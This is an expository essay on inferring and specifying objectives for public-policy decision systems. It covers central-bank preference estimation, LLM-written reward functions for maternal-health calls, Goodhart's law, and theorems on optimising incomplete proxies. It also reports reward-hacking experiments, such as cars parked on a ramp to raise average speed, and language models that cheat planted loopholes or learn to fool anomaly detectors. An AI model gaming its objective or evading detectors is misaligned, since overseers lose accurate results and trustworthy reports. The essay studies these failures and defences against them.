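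Some ambiguity does no harm. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best rule, and neither does adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over an endless run the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. An agency that gets points for improving its bridge can therefore have the same objective, in effect, as one that gets points for the bridge's condition. However, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record because it makes every rule equally good, so an analyst has to exclude such answers by assumption.

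Economists have faced the same problem with central banks. They usually assume a quadratic loss and look for the weights that best explain past interest rates. In a simple version, the bank minimises $\pi^2 + \lambda h^2$, where $\pi$ is the gap between inflation and its target and $h$ is the gap between output and its normal level. If raising output by 1 per cent raises inflation by $\kappa$ points, the best response is

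$$h = -\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\,\pi.$$

Suppose the bank lets output fall 1 per cent below normal for every point of excess inflation. Then $\lambda = \kappa$. An analyst who believes that $\kappa$ is 0.5 will infer that the bank puts a weight of 0.5 on output, and one who believes that $\kappa$ is 0.25 will infer half that weight. An error in the analyst's model of the economy therefore causes an error in the estimated objective.

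Caution caused by uncertainty can also look like a preference. Suppose a bank wants to reduce inflation by 2 points, and each point it adds to its interest rate reduces inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank minimises the expected squared miss, it will raise the rate by only 1.6 points. William Brainard showed in 1967 that this kind of uncertainty makes the best policy less vigorous, as Don notes. But a bank that knows the effect exactly will also choose 1.6 points if its loss includes 0.25 times the square of the rate change. An analyst who ignores uncertainty would therefore conclude that the first bank dislikes changing rates. If that bank later learned that the effect was exactly 1 point, it would raise the rate by 2 points, while a program with the inferred objective would still raise it by only 1.6.

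Tax schedules can be read in the same way. In a standard formula for the best tax rate $\tau$ on top incomes, $g$ is the value the government puts on an extra pound for a top earner, relative to a pound of revenue. Economists can rearrange the formula to find the $g$ that would make an existing rate optimal:

$$g = 1 - \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,a\,e.$$

$a$ is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and $e$ measures how strongly reported income responds to taxes. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the implied weight is 0.5 if $e$ is 0.25 and zero if $e$ is 0.5. If $e$ is 0.6, the weight is −0.2, as if the government would pay to make top earners poorer. More likely, legislators underestimated how people would respond or never made the calculation.

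Legal limits can mislead an analyst too. An education authority that is not allowed to close village schools will seem to value them highly, and a program that learned this apparent preference would keep them open after the law changed. Audit costs and a political deal explain much of the IRS's audit pattern before 2024, which would otherwise suggest that it cared more about a dollar of overclaimed credits than a dollar of hidden business income. Elections may make economic policy misleading in a similar way. *Macroeconomic Policy and Government Popularity in Norway 1963-1986* (Sørensen, 1987) studies how policy and support for the governing parties affect each other. If a government spends more whenever its poll ratings fall, and they fall when unemployment rises, it will seem to care about the unemployed.

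Usually the analyst also has to guess the form of the objective. Economists who tried to derive implicit preference functions for Belgium, France and the Netherlands assumed a form and still had fewer equations than unknowns. The newer *OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) searches for the formula instead of assuming its form. It trains a neural network to give the highest scores to the decisions people made, then looks for a short formula that reproduces those scores. Language-model agents suggest variables and interpret the results.

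Ma and colleagues applied it to quarterly central-bank decisions, grouped into five classes from large easing to large tightening. In the formula it found, the bank minimises the squared distance between its decision and a target. The target rises with the strength of the economy and with recent tightening, and falls with financial fragility and with the level of tightness the bank inherited. The formula, which has 11 numerical parameters, predicted the exact class in 78.6 per cent of later quarters and the direction in 85.7 per cent. The best competing language-model method predicted the exact class in 70.5 per cent.

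This is a good forecast, but it reveals little about what the bank wants. Any decision rule $y = f(x)$ can be rewritten as minimising $(y - f(x))^2$, so a formula of this kind describes the bank's habits in the form of an objective. It doesn't show whether the bank tightens in a strong economy because it fears inflation, asset bubbles or something else, and the right action would depend on the motive if growth stopped causing inflation. The system also found a second formula, with an explicit constraint, that got 71.4 per cent of classes and 78.6 per cent of directions right. These percentages would be consistent with a test of 14 quarters, in which case the two formulas' scores differ by one quarter's prediction on each measure.

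The method did better on artificial problems with a known answer. On 99 problems built from physics equations, it ranked the options exactly as the true objective did in 88 cases when there were five options, and in 78 when the choice was continuous. But the simulated decision-makers were maximising an objective, apart from random noise, and were not constrained by laws or voters.

### Describing the objective in words

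Officials could instead say what they want and leave the formula to a language model. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, tested this on ARMMAN's phone calls to mothers. The usual reward treats all mothers alike, but ARMMAN's staff sometimes want to favour a particular group. The Decision-Language Model works as follows:

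1. A person writes a request, such as one to favour older mothers. The language model also receives a list of the recorded features of each mother and instructions for writing the code.
2. The language model writes two candidate reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule for each candidate in a simulation.
4. The program runs each rule and tabulates how the time mothers spend engaged is divided among groups, for instance by age, education and income.
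5. The language model reads these tables and picks the candidate that best fits the request. The winner goes into the prompt for another round.

Behari and colleagues built the simulation from anonymised records of 7,668 mothers and tested 16 requests, using Google's Gemini Pro as the language model. They did not deploy the system. They scored the results for each request with a reward function they had written themselves, which the language model never saw. A score of 0 meant the results were no better than phoning mothers at random, and 1 meant they were as good as those of a rule trained on the researchers' reward. ARMMAN's usual reward scored 0.57 on average, the language model's first attempts 0.87, and the full loop 0.93. The full loop beat the usual reward on all 16 requests, and the extra rounds significantly improved the results on eight of them.

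Requests that name two groups are harder, because the groups compete for calls. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a reward function when another candidate was better for both. Their Social Choice Language Model generates 20 candidates in much the same way, but the language model no longer makes the final choice. The system uses simulations to score each candidate on each part of the request. The user decides whether to pick the candidate with the highest sum, product or minimum of these scores. These are the welfare functions discussed earlier, applied to parts of a request instead of citizens.

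If every estimated score is between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true score, the chosen candidate's result is worse than the best achievable one by at most a fraction $1-\alpha^2$, which is 19 per cent when $\alpha = 0.9$.

The tests used simulated groups of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The researchers had to invent the effects of a call, because ARMMAN's records contained too few calls to estimate them well. They measured the benefit to the groups named in the request and the unintended shift among groups it didn't mention:

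| Method | Gain for the named groups (summed % change) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| The same, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| The same, with shifts scored separately | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Telling the Decision-Language Model to leave other groups alone eliminated the benefit and barely reduced the shift. Scoring that goal separately cut the shift by about two thirds without any loss to the named groups. It therefore seems wise to make each goal a separate term that someone can check, instead of adding another sentence to the request.

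Both systems run many simulations for each request. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model in advance. This approach also suits non-profits that can't send sensitive data to a commercial model. The training data are pairs of reward functions, and each pair comes with a judgement of which function better fits a request. These judgements are noisy, and Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more of them is unlikely to help, because people disagree about vague requests and change their minds.

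Their method therefore distrusts close verdicts. If judges prefer the first function with probability $q$, the training replaces $q$ with the least favourable value within

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of distrust. With $\rho = 0.04$, an even split counts as 60 to 40 against whichever function the model currently favours, so the model learns not to be confident about it. Kim and colleagues report that the method copes with noisy judgements better than standard training does, and performs about as well as the Decision-Language Model at a much lower running cost.

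The correction shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so it gives no protection against a mistake that all the judges share. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on general chatbot data and simulates noise by flipping preferences at random. Random flips differ from the unanimous error that judges would make if they all took "technically challenged" to mean "illiterate".

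### Checking the code against the request

One of Behari and colleagues' 16 requests concerned "technically challenged" women, by which the researchers meant those who rely on a husband's or relative's phone. The language model's first attempt favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. In their example of the refined code, a woman gets priority only if she uses her husband's phone *and* has a link to certain health organisations, so a woman who borrows her sister's phone gets none. Behari and colleagues acknowledge that such vague requests may need more human feedback. A stronger language model would write better code, but unless it asked, it would still have to guess what the phrase meant.

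An official who can read code might catch that mistake, because the condition is visible in the code. The size of a weight is harder to judge. For a request to favour older mothers, the researchers' reward counts an engaged mother in the oldest group 21 times as much as any other engaged mother. Their example of the refined code counts her only 1.2 times as much. Both formulas favour older mothers, but few health workers could tell from either one how many younger mothers would lose their calls.

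Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts monitor the tables of results by group, but these tables show a weight's effect only on the groups they list. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a request to favour women on low incomes also reduced engagement among highly educated women. An official who looked only at the income table would have missed this reduction.

The last stage of Frisch's method suggests a more demanding check. Before the new reward takes effect, the program could list some of the women who would gain or lose a call because of it, and a health worker who knows them could say whether the changes make sense. The health worker might then notice the woman with the borrowed phone. Nobody has shown how often this would work, since both teams scored their systems with measures that researchers had defined and not by asking health workers. The check would fail if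 the organisation's records didn't include what made a woman's case urgent and the health worker didn't know it either.

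## Optimising an incomplete objective

Even an objective that officials have checked carefully will probably leave something out. The omission may do little harm while a system makes modest changes, but a great deal of harm once the system maximises its score.

Suppose a rail agency has a budget of 10 and spends $a$ on punctuality, which it measures, and $b$ on safety, which it does not. The true value of the service is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the unit before. The agency has a computer maximise punctuality.

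| Punctuality $a$ | Safety $b$ | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the agency is spending too little on punctuality, so moving money there raises both the measured score and the true value. After an even split, the score keeps rising but the true value falls, and beyond a split of 8 to 2 in favour of punctuality, passengers are worse off than at the start. An official who tried the target for a year and saw the service improve would therefore have good evidence about small shifts in spending, but no evidence about large ones.

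In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when the authorities rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any target. A related law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the same decade, holds that the more an indicator counts in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Schools that drill pupils for a test are a standard example.

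Campbell's law depends on people changing their behaviour, as taxpayers may when they learn what triggers an audit. The harm in the rail example does not require such a change. It comes from what the agency gives up to improve its punctuality figures, which stay accurate.

### When an omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is general under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of attributes, such as punctuality and safety. The true value $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ works like the budget. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as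 high as possible.

If the world settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its minimum. If safety, for example, were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve punctuality and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

The result is not always bad. If the law required the rail agency to spend at least 4 on safety, the computer would stop at 6 and 4, which is worth 4.45, more than the starting point. The harm depends on how low the minimum is and how much the omitted attribute matters.

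Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when the harm has no limit. Take any level of true value $u$ and consider the states that are both possible and at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s) \ge u\}.$$

The condition is that this set is closed and bounded for every $u$. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, optimisation ends at or below $u$, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

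The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero, if attributes contribute separately to true value and resource use, and if a further unit of any attribute always uses a non-negligible amount of resources. If a unit of punctuality were always worth two units of safety, sensitivity would never shrink, and the agency would be right to put all its resources into punctuality.

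In the rail example, safety can't fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. The loss can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse, such as a backlog of repairs. The theorem also applies only to the end point of optimisation, and a real agency may stop long before reaching it.

### Nine faulty proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this effect in four simulators: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. They wrote nine faulty proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the results with a fuller "true" reward. Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward, and for four of those the drop came abruptly at a certain network size.

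They sorted the proxies into three types, which they illustrated with traffic:

| Type | The fault | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The right considerations with the wrong relative importance | Commute time and acceleration both count, but acceleration, which increases emissions, counts too little |
| Wrong concept | A different quantity stands in for the intended one | Average speed replaces commute time |
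| Wrong scope | The measurement covers too small an area or period | Sensors cover only highways, so congestion moves to local streets |

The IRS's apparent focus on overclaimed credits would be a fault of scope, because overclaimed credits are only part of what people underpay. Of the nine proxies, those that lowered the true reward were one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. Nine proxies are too few to rank the types of fault by danger.

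The clearest failure involved a highway on-ramp. The network controlled some of the cars, and its reward was the average speed of all traffic. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp never reached their destinations. Tests of only the small networks would not have revealed this problem.

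Such failures occurred even when the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of their cases, including some where the true reward fell. In the Atari game, with a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as in the rail example.

### The pandemic case

The COVID-19 tests used a simulator that Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. It simulates a town hour by hour as people move between homes, schools, shops and a hospital. In the original experiments the town had 1,000 residents and room for 10 critically ill patients. Every day the program sees test results and hospital numbers, and can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which runs from stage 0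 to stage 4. If $n$ is the number of people in critical condition, the original reward for each day is

$$r = -0.4\,\max\left(\frac{n-10}{10},\,0\right) - 0.1\left(\frac{\text{stage}}{4}\right)^{1.5},$$

with a further small penalty for changing stage. By this formula, a day of the strictest restrictions costs as much as having 2.5 patients more than the hospital can take. Ten critical patients cost nothing, and deaths have no term of their own. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to substitute actual economic costs. Their trained rule did better than the best schedule they had written by hand on every measure they compared.

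Pan and colleagues used a different objective, with a proxy that penalised infections and restrictions and a true reward that also penalised political cost. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reuse the test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and list the weights as 10 for infections, 10 for political cost, 0.1 for the restriction stage and 0.01 for abrupt changes.

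When Pan and colleagues trained networks on the proxy, a larger network tightened restrictions much sooner than a smaller one. Acting early kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is roughly what most people would want from a pandemic response. But the larger network imposed restrictions while hospitals still looked quiet, which Pan and colleagues argue could cause public unrest. They classified it as a failure because it scored worse than the smaller network once they counted political cost.

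This verdict depends on whether political cost belongs in the true objective. The phrase covers several different things:

- People may stop obeying restrictions when they can't see a reason for them. This is a fact about how society responds, so it belongs in the transition model. The simulator already gives each person a probability of flouting the rules, and a designer could make it rise when restrictions arrive without visible cause.
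- Unrest can injure people and damage property. Those harms belong in the reward, with a weight that somebody can defend.
- Citizens are entitled to reasons when a government closes their schools and businesses. As with other rights, a firm rule protects this better than a penalty does, for example a duty to publish forecasts or hold a vote.
- Ministers may lose popularity. If this counted, the system would have a reason to wait until the wards were full, at the expense of the patients in them.

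A single term for political cost combines compliance, the harms of unrest, the need for public reasons and ministers' popularity, and treats popularity as being as legitimate a concern as the other three. It would be better to model compliance, count the harms of unrest, require public reasons and leave popularity out. By that standard the larger network may have found the better rule, though we can't tell from the simulation without an estimate of how people would react to early restrictions. If ignoring popularity would lead to a government losing office and its restrictions being repealed, the transition model can include those consequences too.

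The diabetes simulator shows even more clearly that someone has to choose which reward counts as "true". Pan and colleagues treated a patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same treatment rule had succeeded.

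### Staying close to a trusted rule

Laidlaw and colleagues propose keeping the new decision rule close to a baseline rule that people already trust. Designers tend to choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in familiar conditions. Average speed, for instance, is a good guide to commute times as long as no cars are parked on the ramp. They call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the baseline rule produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy results in a lower true reward than following the baseline rule.

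Let $\mu_0(s,a)$ be the share of time, discounted for delay, that the baseline rule spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the same share for the new rule. Let $G$ be the new rule's gain over the baseline in proxy reward and $G^*$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline rule. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G^* \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1.$$

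The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new rule has moved from the baseline. Suppose the baseline rule imposes strict restrictions 10 per cent of the time and the new rule does so 20 per cent of the time, with the same mix of conditions under each level of restriction. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.11. If $r$ is 0.8, the new rule is certain to be a true improvement once the proxy gain exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. If the new rule instead imposes strict restrictions half the time, the proxy gain has to exceed 0.8. If the baseline never imposes them, $\chi^2$ is infinite and no proxy gain guarantees a true improvement.

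During training, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a rule for differing from the baseline. Chatbot developers commonly use a penalty that compares only how likely the two rules are to choose each action in the same situation, which can miss small differences that add up. In the diabetes simulator, a rule that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost the same as the baseline by that measure, but it left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tested penalties for differences in the situations the rules lead to.

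For the pandemic simulator, their baseline imitated a mixture of strategies that governments had used and strategies that researchers had written by hand. The true reward included political cost, and higher (less negative) numbers are better:

| Decision rule | True reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, staying close in actions (best setting) | −12.20 |
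| Trained on the proxy, staying close in situations reached (best setting) | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

Staying close to the baseline prevented the damage but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that was possible with the true reward. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With one measure of distance, doubling the strength changed the result from −58.08 to −10.60. Another measure was less sensitive to the penalty's strength and beat the baseline at six of the seven strengths tested.

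Liu and colleagues object that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which an agency could not do. They also found that the network that estimates the distance between rules had learned almost nothing in the original traffic and pandemic runs. Their own method considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the baseline, and trains the rule to do as well as possible under the worst of them. It had better worst-case results than the earlier method across their tests. They also chose the correlation by worst-case results, so they did not need the true reward. The designer still has to believe that the real correlation is close to the one assumed.

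A variant of the method assumes that the designer can list every consideration and is unsure only of the weights. Training also shows which weights would make the rule perform worst, and the designer can use this to revise the proxy. But the variant lost some of its advantage when Liu and colleagues scored it on considerations missing from the list, and the difficulty in the pandemic case came entirely from a missing consideration.

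No method of this kind can correct a fault in the baseline. If past governments reacted too late, a system that has to stay close to their decisions will also tend to react late. The penalty discourages any unfamiliar rule, whether it is harmful or much better.

### Revising the objective as results arrive

An agency can keep changing the objective instead of limiting the decision rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a small increase would currently do the most good per unit of resources. The system must also reduce an attribute the proxy omits only to improve one it includes, and it must not change the world too quickly between reviews.

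In the rail example, punctuality has the higher sensitivity until the budget is evenly split, and safety has it after that. If the agency reviews the objective after every 2 units of spending moved, the computer raises punctuality spending from 2 units to 4 and then to 6. The agency then sees that safety has the higher sensitivity and changes the target. The service is worth 4.45 at this point, close to the maximum. If the agency waits until the computer has moved 7 units, 9 units go to punctuality and 1 to safety, and the service is worth 4.00, less than at the start. The agency therefore needs to review the objective more often when the system moves spending faster.

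The reviewers also have to notice that safety is getting worse, even though the agency does not measure it. Complaints, inspections and accident reports can help, but some harms appear years after the decisions that caused them, and others can't be undone. Revising the objective works best for quick, visible and reversible effects, such as longer queues, and worst for rare events such as train crashes.

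Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard without a complete list of what was omitted. It can also block useful changes. The rail agency has already spent its whole budget, so if it had to keep safety spending at 8, it could not improve punctuality at all. In theory, the agency can solve this by combining the two ideas. At each review, it lets the system trade only the most and least sensitive attributes against each other and freezes the rest. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, but it requires the agency to know the sensitivity of everything that matters, and an agency that knew that much could have written a nearly complete objective in the first place.

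### Detecting abnormal rules

Pan and colleagues suggest a check that an agency could run before adopting a rule. It compares the new rule with a trusted one, day by day, in the situations the new rule produces. If the two would often lead to different actions, a detector flags the new rule as possible reward hacking.

They tested detectors on rules that one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic according to the true reward. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic rule as more abnormal than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

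| Detector | Speed replaces commute time | Speed measured only near the ramp | Political cost omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | 52.7% | 74.6% | 45.2% |
| Average difference (Hellinger) | 55.4% | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| Range of differences (Hellinger) | 71.4% | 57.1% | 88.1% |

Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, in at least one case. The last detector did well in the pandemic case, perhaps because a rule can match the trusted rule on most days and differ sharply on a few, which widens the range more than it raises the average. But that result comes from only 13 rules, six of them problematic. An agency would also have to choose a detector without knowing which fault to look for.

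Even a perfect detector of differences would not show an agency whether a different rule was worse. A rule that tightened restrictions early would look abnormal beside a trusted rule that waited, whether or not acting early was right. The sensible response to an alarm is to have people examine the days on which the rules disagree, rather than reject the new rule automatically. If the trusted rule has the same fault as the new one, there will be no alarm. Pan and colleagues add that a system trained to avoid setting off the detector may learn to fool it.

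### Language models that game their objectives

The networks in these experiments were small, and much of the newer research concerns language models that carry out tasks as agents. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reports from 2025 of models that exploited flaws in coding tasks during training. It distinguishes this from gaming by finished models in use, such as the well-known problem of flattering the user. A public body that buys a finished model needs evidence of how it behaves in use, which training records alone can't provide.

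*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests finished models on 21 text games with planted loopholes, so that researchers can check whether a model has used one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined a high rate of honest wins with a low rate of cheating, so a model can play well without cheating more. But a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, and results varied even among loopholes of the same type. An agency therefore can't assume that a model with a good record in scheduling inspections will behave well when allocating housing.

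It is harder to find out why models behave this way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that companies train their leading models with private methods that mix many influences, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of maximising a reward. The paper instead describes experiments in which smaller, openly available models were trained directly on simple grid worlds built for safety research. In one of these worlds, the visible reward and the safety score are the same. Four existing models scored between 43.7 and 46.0 there without extra training, against an estimated maximum of about 45. Capable models can therefore do well on safety when the reward includes it, which is some reason to work on the objective as well as the model.

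An agency could plant loopholes in its own simulator to test a system before adopting it. The test would use the agency's own task, but it would cover only faults that somebody had thought of. The rail agency's computer could pass every such test and still move all the money out of safety, because the agency's formula rewards that even when the simulator has no bugs.

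## Errors in the model of society

An agency can have exactly the right objective and still choose badly if its transition model is wrong. Even a small error in the model produces larger forecast errors as the agency plans further ahead. Suppose a health ministry's model has infections rising by 5 per cent a week when they really rise by 7 per cent. After one week the forecast is about 2 per cent too low, which few people would notice. After 20 weeks it is 31 per cent too low.

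### How accurate the model has to be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who put a social welfare function inside an MDP, also worked out how accurate a model must be to guarantee a nearly optimal decision rule. They measure a model's error by its *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the true probabilities $p$ of the next state with the model's estimates $\hat p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln \frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

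The divergence is zero if the two match. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the welfare that the government is willing to lose compared with the best possible rule, and let $\Delta W$ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals of discounted welfare. A rule that loses no more than $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to exist if, for every state and every action,

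$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2}.$$

The theorem covers the average and the geometric mean of citizens' welfare, but not the minimum.

The limit is strict because errors compound. If the largest divergence is $d$, the model's estimate of an action's expected future value can be off by up to $\sqrt{2d}\,\Delta W$. The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies this bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$. A rule that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can then lose up to twice the accumulated error at each choice, which multiplies the bound by another $2/(1-\gamma)$. The total loss is therefore at most $\sqrt{8d}\,\Delta W/(1-\gamma)^2$, and keeping this below $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem's condition.

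Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1 in each step and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted total then lies between 0 and 10, so $\Delta W = 10$. If the government will accept a loss of 1, the divergence must stay below $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. For a bridge whose true probability of decay is 0.5, the estimate must be within about 0.025 percentage points of that value. An agency would need records of about four million bridge-years to get a standard error that small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated loss still a tenth of the range, the limit is ten thousand times smaller.

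This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test is no evidence that a rule is bad. In the earlier bridge example with a discount factor of 0.9, repairing the bridge only when it is poor is the best rule for any decay probability up to about 0.93. If an agency put the probability at 0.8 instead of 0.5, its error would be almost two million times the limit, but it would still choose the right rule.

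It is also hard to know whether a model meets the condition. It applies to every action in every state, including actions that nobody has tried, and calculating the divergence exactly requires already knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge this, and think it unlikely that governments could use such rules as their main tool for social decisions.

### Blocking actions that leave no acceptable future

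Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore propose a weaker goal, a *safe* rule. The government sets a minimum acceptable level of future welfare, $\omega$. An action is safe if the best welfare still achievable afterwards, averaged over the states the action may lead to, is at least $\omega$. A filter removes actions that it can't show to be safe, and the original rule chooses among the rest. The filter works with any rule, even one that nobody can inspect, such as a rule built on a language model.

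Because the model may be wrong, the filter needs a margin for error. With the same numbers as before and $\omega = 5$, it allows an action only if its estimated value is at least 5.5 plus the margin. The part of the margin that covers model error is $200\sqrt{d/2}$. No action can be worth more than 10, so if $d$ is above about 0.001, the filter blocks every action. For the bridge, that corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the decay probability. This tolerance is about 90 times looser than what a nearly optimal rule requires, but few forecasts of how society will respond to a new policy are that accurate.

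Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that the system stops operating when the filter blocks every action. A government can't do the same, because an interest rate stays at some level and an epidemic continues whether or not anyone decides anything. If leaving things as they are is one of the actions, the filter has blocked that too, so somebody has to decide in advance who takes over.

"Safe" is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. An action with a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 8 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 0 can count as safe because its average is 7.2. And the definition counts a state as acceptable if some rule could still produce good results from there, even if the rule in use would not.

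Both guarantees assume that citizens' utilities never change. Suppose a council is considering turning a car park into a garden. Residents rate the car park 6 and say they would rate the garden 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the car park is worth 60 and the garden 40. But if residents grow to like the garden and rate it 7 from the third year, the garden is worth 64.3, and the council should build it. Better forecasts of traffic or plant growth would not reveal this mistake.

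Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that one can challenge the assumption that preferences stay fixed, but say it is unclear how to model changing preferences. If a model included such changes, a system could raise its score by changing what people want. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that a recommendation algorithm can learn to shift its users' preferences to serve its own objective. A health system could score better by getting patients used to long waits. The designer would have to decide whether to count people's preferences from before or after the change, which is a question about the objective as well as the model.

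### Interest rates as a test case

Monetary policy is a good case for studying how much the model matters, because central banks have long records and many economists use a similar objective of keeping inflation near its target and output near its normal level.

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, fitted two models of the American economy, one linear and one using small neural networks, to 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. The neural network model fitted better, with a mean squared error about 25 per cent lower. They then used reinforcement learning to produce interest-rate rules for each simulated economy. The loss to minimise was half the squared gap between inflation and 2 per cent, plus half the squared gap between output and its normal level.

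To compare rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the same 20 years with each rule setting the interest rate, keeping the shocks they had estimated from the record with each model. One was a well-known rule by the economist John Taylor, which raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by 0.5 points for each per cent of extra output. The "balanced approach" responds twice as strongly to output. The last column of the table shows how much inflation and output varied, relative to Taylor's rule, in a separate test in 11 other economic models.

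| Rule | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy | Variability in 11 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual interest rates | 1.91 | 1.91 | n/a |
| Taylor's rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Balanced approach | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Linear rule trained in the linear economy | 1.80 | n/a | 0.88 |
| Linear rule trained in the neural-network economy | n/a | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| The same, also using last quarter's figures | n/a | 1.24 | 0.81 |
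| Nonlinear rule trained in the neural-network economy | n/a | 1.04 | not tested |

The largest improvement was a fall in the loss from 1.91 to 1.04, or about 45 per cent, but in the linear economy the best trained rule reduced the loss by only 6 per cent. Taylor's rule does about as well as the actual interest rates in one economy and much worse in the other. To estimate how much the trained rule would help, an official would first have to know which economy is closer to the real one.

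A model that fits past data better may still be wrong about the effects of policy. In Hinterlang and Tänzer's neural-network model of the economy, raising interest rates when output is below normal increases inflation, the opposite of what central banks expect. They suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. The pattern is also a large part of why Taylor's rule does so badly in the model. A rule trained in this model can lower its loss by relying on a relationship that may have been a coincidence of one decade.

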